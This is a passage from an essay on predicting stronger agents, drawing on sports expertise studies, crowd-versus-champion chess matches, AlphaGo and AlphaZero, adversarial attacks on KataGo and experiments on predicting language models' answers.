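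Novices listed about as many options as experts, but different ones. They averaged 0.68 relevant options per rally on video, so they must have listed no relevant option in at least 32 per cent of cases. The same calculation gives at least 7 per cent for experts. Novices also chose the first option they listed in 79 per cent of video rallies, so they probably made many of their errors before comparing any options. Omitting relevant options therefore seems to explain a good part of their failure in tennis, although the experiment was small, with 26 people and 14 rallies.

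Research on soccer gives more weight to how players rank the options. In *Anticipation and Situation Assessment Skills in Soccer* (2020), Basevitch, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed ten clips of attacking play to 19 high-skill and 21 low-skill players. The clips stopped just as the player with the ball was about to act, or 200 or 400 milliseconds earlier. Participants predicted what would happen, listed the plausible options and ranked them by their threat to the defence.

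High-skill players predicted better, listed fewer irrelevant options and ranked the relevant ones more accurately. Their advantage in ranking was larger when the last frame stayed on the screen than when the screen went blank. Low-skill players looking at the frozen frame can still see every teammate who might receive the ball, so forgetting players' positions can't explain their errors. They have trouble judging which pass is dangerous. This is only indirect evidence about prediction, because the most threatening pass isn't necessarily the most likely one.

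Soccer players who predict accurately also do more than take the first option that comes to mind. In three experiments reported in *Complex Perceptual-Cognitive Expertise in a Simulated Task Environment*, Ward, Ericsson and Williams (2013) found that a mental model of the developing situation explained good predictions better than the take-the-first rule did. Players who listed more relevant options predicted better, and those who listed more irrelevant ones predicted worse. The total number of options mattered less than their relevance.

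The skill seems fairly specific to the sport. Belling and colleagues gave college and recreational soccer players a short online test of soccer judgement along with general tests of mental ability. The soccer test distinguished the two groups better than the general tests did. A person with excellent general abilities might therefore still predict a soccer player badly, which fits the idea that capability gaps are specific to particular domains.

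### What the experts and novices had in common

The novices in these experiments already knew a lot about the experts. Both groups wanted to win the point or solve the problem, and both knew the rules. In tennis, a novice who understood nothing else about the opponent still knew that the shot would probably land in one of four quarters of the court.

They also had similar bodies. Experts are generally better than novices at telling a real handball penalty throw from a faked one, and the advantage seems to come from both performing and watching such movements. A predictor can't draw on that experience when the agent has a different kind of body or wants something the predictor has never wanted. Human experiments probably make prediction look easier than it would be in such cases.

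The choice of test situations biases the results in the opposite direction. Murphy and colleagues selected rallies in which the receiving player was under extreme time pressure, and the chess study used positions with several reasonable moves. Novices would probably predict an expert's routine shots and recaptures much more often.

None of the experts relied on facts unknown to the novices' field. A student who sees the physicist's energy equation can check it with a law from an introductory course, and a tennis novice can understand why the opponent hit the ball there by watching the rest of the rally. Strong uncontainability would require an expert whose method still looked unworkable after the novice had seen it, and these experiments did not include one.

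## Matches between a stronger player and a team with more time or tools

The novices in these laboratory studies worked alone and had seconds or minutes to answer. Outside the laboratory, a weaker predictor can recruit other people, think for days and use a computer. Three world champions have played chess on the internet against tens of thousands of opponents, who voted on their side's moves. The results indicate how well the teams played, and team members also wrote about which of the champion's moves they had expected.

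### Three champions against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played White against a "World Team" on a Microsoft games site. Every other day, Microsoft posted Kasparov's move with recommendations from four coaches, and people then had 18 hours to vote on a reply (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). The coaches were strong players aged 14 to 19, including Irina Krush, who was 15. More than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

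The effective team was much smaller. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimated that about 5,000 people voted and that 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the coaches' moves. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. They used chess programs and tables of solved endgames, and some were very strong players. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who exchanged analysis with Krush, won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the match.

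Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, played a similar match on the site Chess.com in 2024. Green's *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* reports that Anand beat a team of 68,969 people in only 24 moves. The team had four coaches, none of them a grandmaster. It found a good new move in the opening, as the 1999 team had, but lost soon afterwards. The game took 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

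Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played the Chess.com community in April and May 2025. The game was freestyle chess, also called Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are of little use. The team had 24 hours to vote on each move, and five coaches advised it. Chess.com's preview, *Announcing*, had forecast that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, and by a wide margin. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team instead forced a draw on move 32 by repeating the same position three times.

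Later that year an even larger crowd lost to a much weaker opponent, Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher who is an international master, one rank below grandmaster.

| Opponent | People on the team | Coaches | Moves | Average days per pair of moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1999 | over 50,000 | 4 | 62 | 2.0 | Kasparov won |
| Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | 4 | 24 | 1.2 | Anand won |
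| Carlsen, 2025 | over 143,000 | 5 | 32 | 1.4 | draw |
| Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | 2 | 41 | 1.5 | Rozman won |

Fewer people worked on each move than the headcounts, because a single vote was enough to join a Chess.com team. In the Carlsen match, members cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, which is roughly a ninth of the team. A similar share of the team voted on each move in the Kasparov and Rozman matches.

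### Kasparov's thirty-fifth move

The best documented test of a team's foresight came late in the 1999 game, when the queens were off the board and both sides were racing to promote pawns. Krush describes this phase in *Kasparov Versus the World*. The analysts had studied one possible reply by Kasparov in depth, a king move towards the centre, but he offered to trade bishops instead. The team declined by giving check with its bishop.

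Kasparov then had only five legal moves. He could block the check with his bishop or rook, or move his king to one of three squares. The team had concentrated on the king move back towards the centre. Kasparov instead put his king in the corner, far from the pawns where it seemed to be needed. Krush was so surprised that she suspected Microsoft had transmitted the move incorrectly.

The corner had two advantages that became clear only several moves later. It left a file open for Kasparov's rook to support his advancing pawn. It also meant that a black knight capturing his bishop would not give check, so Black would not gain a vital move. The team was surprised because the corner's purpose was so hard to see that the analysts had dismissed it or never looked at it seriously. Anyone who knows the rules could have listed all five options in a few seconds.

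Only one person, the international master Ken Regan, had looked at the corner move. The day before, he had e-mailed another analyst a paragraph about it, building on a suggestion by Florin Felecan, one of the coaches, that the king might go to the neighbouring square. Regan showed that Black's most natural plan, pushing a pawn twice in a row, would lose by force. According to Krush, this paragraph was all that was left of the team's preparation. She and three helpers worked from it through the night and found a defence.

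On the next move, that defence depended on a king move, which won the vote with 37.7 per cent. The losing pawn push that Regan had warned about got 37.1 per cent. One move later the team surprised Kasparov by advancing a pawn a single square to clear a path for its knight. He switched to what he called his reserve line, and admitted afterwards that he had overlooked how much the pawn move helped Black.

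Something similar had happened in the opening. Krush publicly predicted that Kasparov would retreat a knight to one square, but he chose another. She had still spent more than a week preparing a new queen move against the retreat he played, and Kasparov called the queen move great. A team can therefore be prepared for a stronger player's move even when it predicted a different one.

Kasparov also had an unusual advantage over his predictors, because he read their bulletin board during the game. Like Ismael's box with two lights, he had access to the forecasts about himself, and could use them to steer towards positions the team had not analysed.

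Nobody asked the team to predict every move, so these episodes don't give a success rate for its predictions. Players also tend to write about surprises and leave out the many recaptures that everyone foresaw.

### What a group adds

A group can propose more options than one person. Suppose that each of 20 analysts, working separately, has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of a particular move. The chance that at least one of them does so is

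1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent

Regan's e-mail is an example, although the idea reached Krush through a friendship between two analysts and might easily have gone unread.

Voting can also average out errors. The mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of preferring the better of two moves, and they err independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is 45 per cent, the majority in the larger group is almost certain to be wrong.

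The Carlsen match came close to this second case on move 5. About 35 per cent of voters chose a bishop move that attacked Carlsen's knight and lined it up with his queen, but Carlsen could have replied with a capture that won a piece. The bishop move lost by only 700 votes. Its supporters had all seen the same attractive threat and overlooked the same reply, so their errors could not cancel out as random ones could. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, writing as Fischwitsch, credited a "massive team discussion effort" with overturning an early majority for the blunder.

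Discussion helps because members can check one another's lines. In 1999, Krush kept a tree of variations to which people added suggestions and refutations, so thousands of others did not have to rediscover what one person had found. People could also examine different branches at the same time. With one to two days per pair of moves, this gave the core analysts far more total thinking time than Kasparov had. Extra thinking time did not help individuals in van Opheusden and colleagues' four-in-a-row game, but a second person may notice a pattern that the first has missed.

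### What voting loses

A good plan can fail if a different group of voters chooses each move. Suppose a plan takes four moves and its supporters have a 60 per cent chance of winning each vote, independently of the other votes. They will carry out the whole plan only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). The rest of the time, the team may mix moves from several good plans and end up in a poor position.

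The 1999 team reduced this problem by following one coach, Krush. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, sometimes against the advice of all three other coaches. Marko and Haworth point out that the coaches had to persuade people to vote for a good move as well as find one. Voters narrowly rejected Krush's suggestions on moves 51 and 52, and there were claims of ballot-stuffing in the vote on move 51.

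Later computer analysis shows that the team's losing move against Kasparov in 1999 was a pawn sacrifice on move 54, which Krush had recommended. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw, but Krush, the team's most trusted analyst, and most of the voters misjudged it. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) gives a more common explanation, that Kasparov won after the voters ignored their best advisers at a key moment, but the position was still a draw after the votes in question.

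The voters playing against Rozman often disregarded advice. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* by TarjeiJS, Mattson describes a "capturing fever" that the team's discussion could not stop. The team made a bad pawn advance on move 17, recovered with a creative idea that won by 17 votes, and then fell into a trap on move 21. The team's size and its 24 hours per vote did not make up for the failure to get good analysis to the voters.

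### Holding a draw without predicting the moves

To draw with a stronger player, a team needs an adequate answer to each move after it is played, but it does not have to predict the move. Before Carlsen's fourteenth move, the team listed his likely replies and prepared an answer to each. It also agreed on a sensible bishop move to play if he did something else and there was no obvious objection. Carlsen made a pawn move that was not on the list, so the team played the bishop move and was no worse off for having failed to predict his.

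The end of the game required even less foresight. In a queen endgame, one side can sometimes keep checking the other's king until the position repeats. The checking side has to know that the king can't escape, but it doesn't have to predict where the king will move each time. Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025) reports that the team was split over whether to take this draw or play on and risk losing. Playing for a win would have required much more foresight about what Carlsen could do.

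Carlsen also misjudged moves. On move 12, the voters ignored their coaches and advanced a pawn to attack his queen. The coaches thought this was a serious mistake, and Carlsen was pleased to see it. He later realised the move was good and he had missed a follow-up three moves later that equalised the game. The voters probably hadn't foreseen it either, since the coaches' account suggests that many of them simply liked attacking the queen. A successful move is weak evidence of foresight unless someone recorded the reasons for it beforehand.

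A single draw is also weak evidence that the team had closed the capability gap. Danny Rensch of Chess.com once estimated that the site's voting teams played above 2650. Carlsen was rated 2837 at the time of his match. If the team's strength was 2650, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 75 per cent, which he could reach by winning half of such games and drawing the other half, so a draw would not be very surprising. The 2650 figure is only a rough estimate for an earlier team playing ordinary chess, but it shows why the preview's confidence was misplaced. The preview compared Carlsen with typical members of the site, when his opponent was a team with grandmaster advice.

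Advice is one of several differences between the matches that could explain their results. Chess.com promised in *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* that the coaches would give regular guidance, in a style closer to the 1999 match. Shuffling the pieces also took away Carlsen's opening preparation, though the team could no longer use known openings either.

Carlsen may have given the game less attention than Kasparov gave his own game against the World, which Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing than any other. During the opening moves, Carlsen won one freestyle tournament in Paris and another in Germany, where he won all nine of his games. Rensch reported in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!* that Anand had drawn with more than 5,000 Chess.com members while playing 19 other opponents at the same time. Anand repeated moves when the alternative was a long and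 uncertain struggle. Champions with divided attention may accept draws they would otherwise try to avoid.

Some voters may also have used chess programs, which by 2025 were far stronger than Carlsen and free to download. The near-blunder on move 5 suggests that most voters did not, because any modern program would have rejected the bishop move. But a few trusted members with programs could have influenced thousands of votes, and the result alone doesn't rule this out.

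### Help from computers

Tournaments that allow computer assistance can test its effect more directly. In 2005, the chess site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which used the normal starting position but let entrants consult any people or programs. Several grandmasters entered with computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with ratings of roughly 1700 and 1400. They ran several programs on ordinary computers, compared their suggestions, and decided which positions to examine more closely.

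On their own, Cramton and Stephen would have had almost no chance against a grandmaster. The programs supplied the calculation they lacked, and they were skilled at directing the programs. Kasparov later concluded that weak players with a good method of working could beat stronger players who used their machines less well. The capability gap that matters for prediction is therefore between the agent and the predictor's whole system, including its tools and how its members use them.

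A strong player working with a chess program can still fail to beat a stronger program. In 2014, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the ten best players in the world, played four games against Stockfish. In two of them, he had help from Rybka, which had been the strongest program around 2008. In the other two, he had no computer but started a pawn ahead. Overall, he drew two games and lost two.

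Rybka could show Nakamura strong replies that he had missed, so it could improve his predictions as well as his moves. The extra pawn did not help him predict Stockfish's moves. It only made the same level of play more likely to win or draw. A better result in the pawn games would therefore not have shown that Stockfish had become easier to predict.

A large team with tools can still lose to a stronger player, especially when it has little time. In November 2024, more than 106,000 people played against the grandmaster Hans Niemann by voting in real time on three possible moves each turn, according to World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024). Niemann won, even though the team had help from AI, according to the organisers' page *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024). A short list of moves saves voters from having to think of candidates, but they cannot add a move that the list leaves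 out.

Human help for chess programs has lost most of its value since 2005. Programs have gained hundreds of rating points, and a person who overrules one during a normal game will usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any program, people can still contribute by deciding which lines the program should examine for longer. But nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so their contribution is hard to measure.

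A person who uses a current program to predict a stronger player also contributes less than they would have with an older program. They may know which move to expect without being able to explain it, and they are unlikely to notice if the program misses a move. Researchers face a related problem when they use weaker AI systems to judge stronger ones.

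## Game programs that are superhuman in one domain

Kasparov and Carlsen had learned chess from the same tradition as the crowds they faced. A program can learn a game differently and become better at it than any person, but be unable to do anything else. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

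In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as a search procedure combined with two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. The company first trained AlphaGo on human games, including about 30 million moves by strong amateurs, and then had it play against versions of itself.

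### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's policy network had learned to imitate people, so it could estimate how likely a person was to make a given move, as Maia does in chess. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where Go tradition strongly discouraged playing so early. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, an online explainer, the policy network estimated the chance of a person choosing this move at about 1 in 10,000, and professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the game, called it creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to reply. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind.

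A predictor who relied on the policy network's estimate would have incurred a penalty of about 13 bits for move 37. One who knew nothing about Go and rated all 325 empty points as equally likely would have incurred only about 8, so knowledge of how people play made predictions of this move worse.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is still less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose the network gives 200 of the legal moves in a typical position a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Their combined probability is 2 per cent, so one of them would appear about once in every 50 moves in games between people. Most would be blunders, but Move 37 stood out because it was both unlikely and strong. The estimate also came from a network trained on amateur games, and nobody knows how often a professional would have considered the move.

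Only a few of AlphaGo's moves attracted much attention. The program placed 93 stones in the first game, and Lee said afterward that it had made one move no human would have made. In the second game, commentators focused on five of its 106 moves: move 37, three late moves that the professional An Younggil called brilliant, and one that looked like a blatant mistake. But commentators rarely record which moves they expected, so these counts don't show how often they predicted AlphaGo's moves correctly.

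*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared moves from a large set of professional Go games with the choices of KataGo, a program far better than any person. In the first 60 moves of each game, the professionals chose KataGo's move about 40 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the 300 or more legal moves would match it about 0.3 per cent of the time.

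AlphaGo's goal, rather than its superior skill, explains why move 167 in the second game looked like a mistake. The program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it prefers a 99 per cent chance of winning by one and a half points to an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20. An observer who expects it to fight for every point will therefore mispredict its moves when it is ahead, however well the observer plays. An observer who knew the program's exact goal would avoid some of these errors without being any better at Go.

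Other programs of AlphaGo's strength might not have foreseen move 37 either. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that two copies of AlphaGo, trained separately on the same human games, would not necessarily both play it, because training has several sources of randomness. The move would still be partly unpredictable even with no capability gap, as with the chess programs that often disagree with one another.

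People also mispredicted the match's outcome. Lee expected to win in a landslide. Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances. They could judge AlphaGo only by its games five months earlier against Fan Hui, the European champion, and it had improved since then. Even midway through the second game, commentators could not tell who was ahead, while the program's own estimate already favoured AlphaGo. In Vingean uncertainty, people are confident about the result because they know which side is stronger, but with a new program they may not know this until they have watched it win.

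Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own. AlphaGo was ahead when he played move 78, which many professionals called a divine move. The policy network had also given this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search concentrates on moves rated as likely by the policy network, so it had probably spent almost no time on the consequences of move 78. The program replied badly and never recovered. Similarly, in van Opheusden and colleagues' model of four-in-a-row, a low initial rating can keep a good move from being searched further.

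Aja Huang of DeepMind said a few months later that the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep its lead. If so, the move won the game only because the program had failed to foresee it. The estimated probabilities of moves 37 and 78 were about the same, although the stronger player made the first and the weaker player made the second, so surprise alone did not show which player was better.

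### Teaching AlphaZero's moves to grandmasters

Commentators at the Lee match were reacting to moves they had already seen. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) recorded what experts chose before they saw the move picked by AlphaZero, DeepMind's later, self-taught program. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero had learned anything about chess that people had not, and whether the best players could learn it.

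They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play to the alternatives. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at some step of the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same step of an inferior one. If the preferred line increases the presence of the concept, then

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The method picks the vector that satisfies these conditions with the smallest total size of entries, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Other positions that satisfy the same conditions serve as further examples of the concept.

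Schut and colleagues then narrowed the material in three ways:

1. They searched for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
2. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
3. They compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce each remaining concept, and dropped it unless AlphaZero's did so better. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

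Fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts survived the last two steps. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions before trying new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

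| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the positions, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The grandmaster missed the reason for this detour, which seems pointless until White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop four moves later. Because the pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White stands better. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

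The grandmasters could follow such ideas once they saw them, and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". AlphaZero was not strongly uncontainable for them, because its moves looked workable once they had seen them.

The improvement is evidence that study helps, but the experiment was small. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. All four players received the lessons, so there was no untaught group for comparison. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. That would weaken the claim that they had absorbed specific concepts, but it matters less for prediction, because knowing that an agent favours counterintuitive moves also helps people predict what it will do.

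The starting score of 25 per cent greatly exaggerates how unpredictable AlphaZero usually is. In every position of the original pool, AlphaZero preferred a different move from a version of itself just 75 Elo points weaker, which would have an expected score of 39 per cent against it. Almost any predictor would do poorly on such a pool. In ordinary positions, a network imitating 1900-rated amateurs matched the strongest version of Leela, AlphaZero's open-source counterpart, 63 per cent of the time. A low score in hard positions is consistent with a high average if those positions are rare. For example, if one position in 20 was hard, and grandmasters matched AlphaZero in 25 per cent of the hard positions and 65 per cent of the others, they would match it 63 per cent of the time overall.

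Measurements inside the network also suggest that AlphaZero and human players have a lot in common. Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions of network activity produced by AlphaZero's games and by human games, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in each. In the two layers they went on to study, AlphaZero's games produced only about 5 and 3 per cent more directions than human games did. Similar counts don't show that the concepts are the same, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports more direct evidence of overlap. Many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the network's activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

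### Professional Go after 2016

Go professionals have had years to study superhuman programs, much longer than the grandmasters had. Fan Hui said that his games against AlphaGo taught him to see things he had missed, and his world ranking rose from 633 to about 300 within months. Shin and colleagues looked for a similar change across the whole profession in 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021.

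Researchers had KataGo estimate the chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the move a Go professional had made. If the estimates were 55 and 52 per cent, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared.

The players also became more original. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records. This move had been coming later as the records grew, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. These novel moves also improved, from about 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived to about 0.09 points worse afterwards, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game.

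Several checks suggest that memorising the programs' openings can't explain all of the improvement. Move quality rose by a similar amount among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21. Replies improved even after opponents had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of little help.

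These results are only indirect evidence that professionals now predict the programs better. Players who predict KataGo's moves by asking what they would play should succeed more often as their play approaches KataGo's, and the grandmasters' gains on new positions are also consistent with better prediction. However, Shin and colleagues measured move quality, and players can improve without choosing the same moves as the program. They also used KataGo to measure quality, so part of the rise may reflect players adopting preferences that such programs share. Asking professionals to guess KataGo's next move, and comparing those who study with it to those who do not, would test prediction more directly.

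Exposure to superhuman game programs may have made human professionals harder to predict. Professionals now leave known sequences earlier, so a forecaster who relied on games from before 2016 would probably have more trouble predicting their openings than before.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that defeated KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Lee had called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated" when he retired in 2019.

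This program, called an adversary, trained only by playing fixed copies of KataGo. It could not read KataGo's internal settings, but it could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves the network favoured. When the adversary searched ahead, it used these outputs to simulate KataGo's replies. This is prediction by simulation, the last method on Audere's list, and a poor player could use it because someone had supplied a copy of KataGo.

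The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary led KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

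The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger and defend. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo had 10 million steps of search per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

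These results are an exception to the rule that a difference in ratings predicts the score. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, but the adversary scored 97.3 per cent against KataGo, which by the Elo formula puts it more than 600 points above KataGo. No single rating per player can fit all of these results. An observer who forecast the match from the players' general strength would have been almost certain that KataGo would win.

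The adversary did not need perfect forecasts of KataGo's moves. It simulated KataGo answering without search, whereas the real opponent searched thousands of positions. A person could use the method with even less information. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He needed to foresee only that KataGo would misjudge one kind of shape, and could win without predicting most of its moves.

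The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People who understood its strategy adapted it and beat both programs. Knowing why an agent makes an error can therefore generalize to other agents better than a detailed forecast of one agent's moves.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. They trained one version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and attacked it with an adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions.

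| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

Each row involves a newly trained or retrained adversary, so the percentages do not measure a steady trend. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, and ring attacks beat that as well. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge these shapes. They also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 version, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but it was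 weaker when KataGo searched more.

The variants of the ring attack differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against every variant about equally well, but KataGo's training on one variant did not carry over smoothly to the next. Once people had found the blind spot, they could predict that some version of it would survive the next fix, and for several years they were right.

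Finding the weakness in the first place was much harder, and took an opponent trained to search for errors with unlimited access to a copy of KataGo. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practice and analyze games, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before they did. The positions that expose it hardly ever arise in normal games, so a predictor could have scored well on millions of KataGo's ordinary moves and still missed the error that would make it lose almost every game to an opponent that exploited it.

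Some errors by superhuman programs are easier to notice. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program often mishandled ladders, zigzag chases that beginners learn to read early. A beginner who knew this could work out the right move in a ladder and reasonably expect the program to get it wrong, though they could not predict its play elsewhere on the board.

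### Off the board

In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo could only name a point on the grid, pass or resign, and Aja Huang placed its stones. So, like the novice facing Yudkowsky's chess program, a spectator who could never have guessed move 37 could still be sure that AlphaGo would not distract Lee or bribe the referee.

This certainty didn't depend on the program's skill at Go. It would have held if the program had been a thousand times better, but not if the program could also take a new kind of action, such as sending messages to Lee. Few real settings limit an agent to a fixed set of actions like this.

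The certainty also covers only what AlphaGo itself could do, not how people would respond to it. Its games changed how professionals play and contributed to Lee's decision to retire. Even Shin and colleagues, who knew the game well and had 66 years of earlier records, were surprised by how little professional play had improved before the programs arrived.

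## Experiments on predicting language models

Unlike AlphaGo, a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can write any text, so nobody can list everything it might do. Researchers measuring how well a person or another program can predict a language model usually avoid this problem by having them predict something narrow, such as whether the model will answer yes or no to a given question.

### Weak and strong models as targets

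Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, came close to testing directly whether stronger models are harder to predict. They gave 18 models short descriptions and asked a question with two possible answers about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company. Five models acted as predictors. Each predictor saw one description with the target model's answer, then predicted the target's answer to a second description that differed in at most two details. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the predictors' average accuracy.

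| Family of target models | Weakest model tested | Strongest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 65.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 74.6% | 71.6% |

In four of the five families, the strongest model was easier to predict than the weakest. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available at the start of 2026, was 8 percentage points easier to predict than the smallest Qwen model, which is far smaller. Similarly, the chess model Maia-3 predicts strong players better than weak ones, probably because strong players choose more consistently.

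However, more capable models have little room to do better on these tasks. A few facts about an employee do not determine whether that person will quit, so a brilliant model can't predict this much better than an adequate one. Opus 4.5 may therefore have almost no advantage over a small Qwen model on this task, despite being more capable in general. The results do not show how well a predictor could predict a model that solves problems the predictor cannot.

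The predictor's own ability made more difference. The weakest of the five predictors was right 65.0 per cent of the time and the strongest 79.4 per cent, so the strongest made about two fifths fewer errors. Weaker predictors were especially prone to expecting a change that didn't happen. When the target gave the same answer to both descriptions, the weakest predictor forecast different answers 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the strongest.

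Mayne and colleagues sampled the largest Qwen model's answers repeatedly and calculated how often a predictor would be right if it always chose that model's most common answer. Their figures imply a maximum of about 94 per cent. Randomness in the model's answers therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 29 percentage points of error, and the predictors' own mistakes account for the other 23.

### Whether explanations help

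A language model can also explain its answers, which AlphaGo could not. An accurate explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading models. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say yes when asked whether penguins can fly. Chen and colleagues collected many such follow-up questions, asked people what answer the explanation implied, and compared that with the model's actual answer.

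On yes-or-no questions, people's inferences from the model's explanations were right about 80 per cent of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries do not commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations that people rated as more plausible were no more useful for predicting the model's answers.

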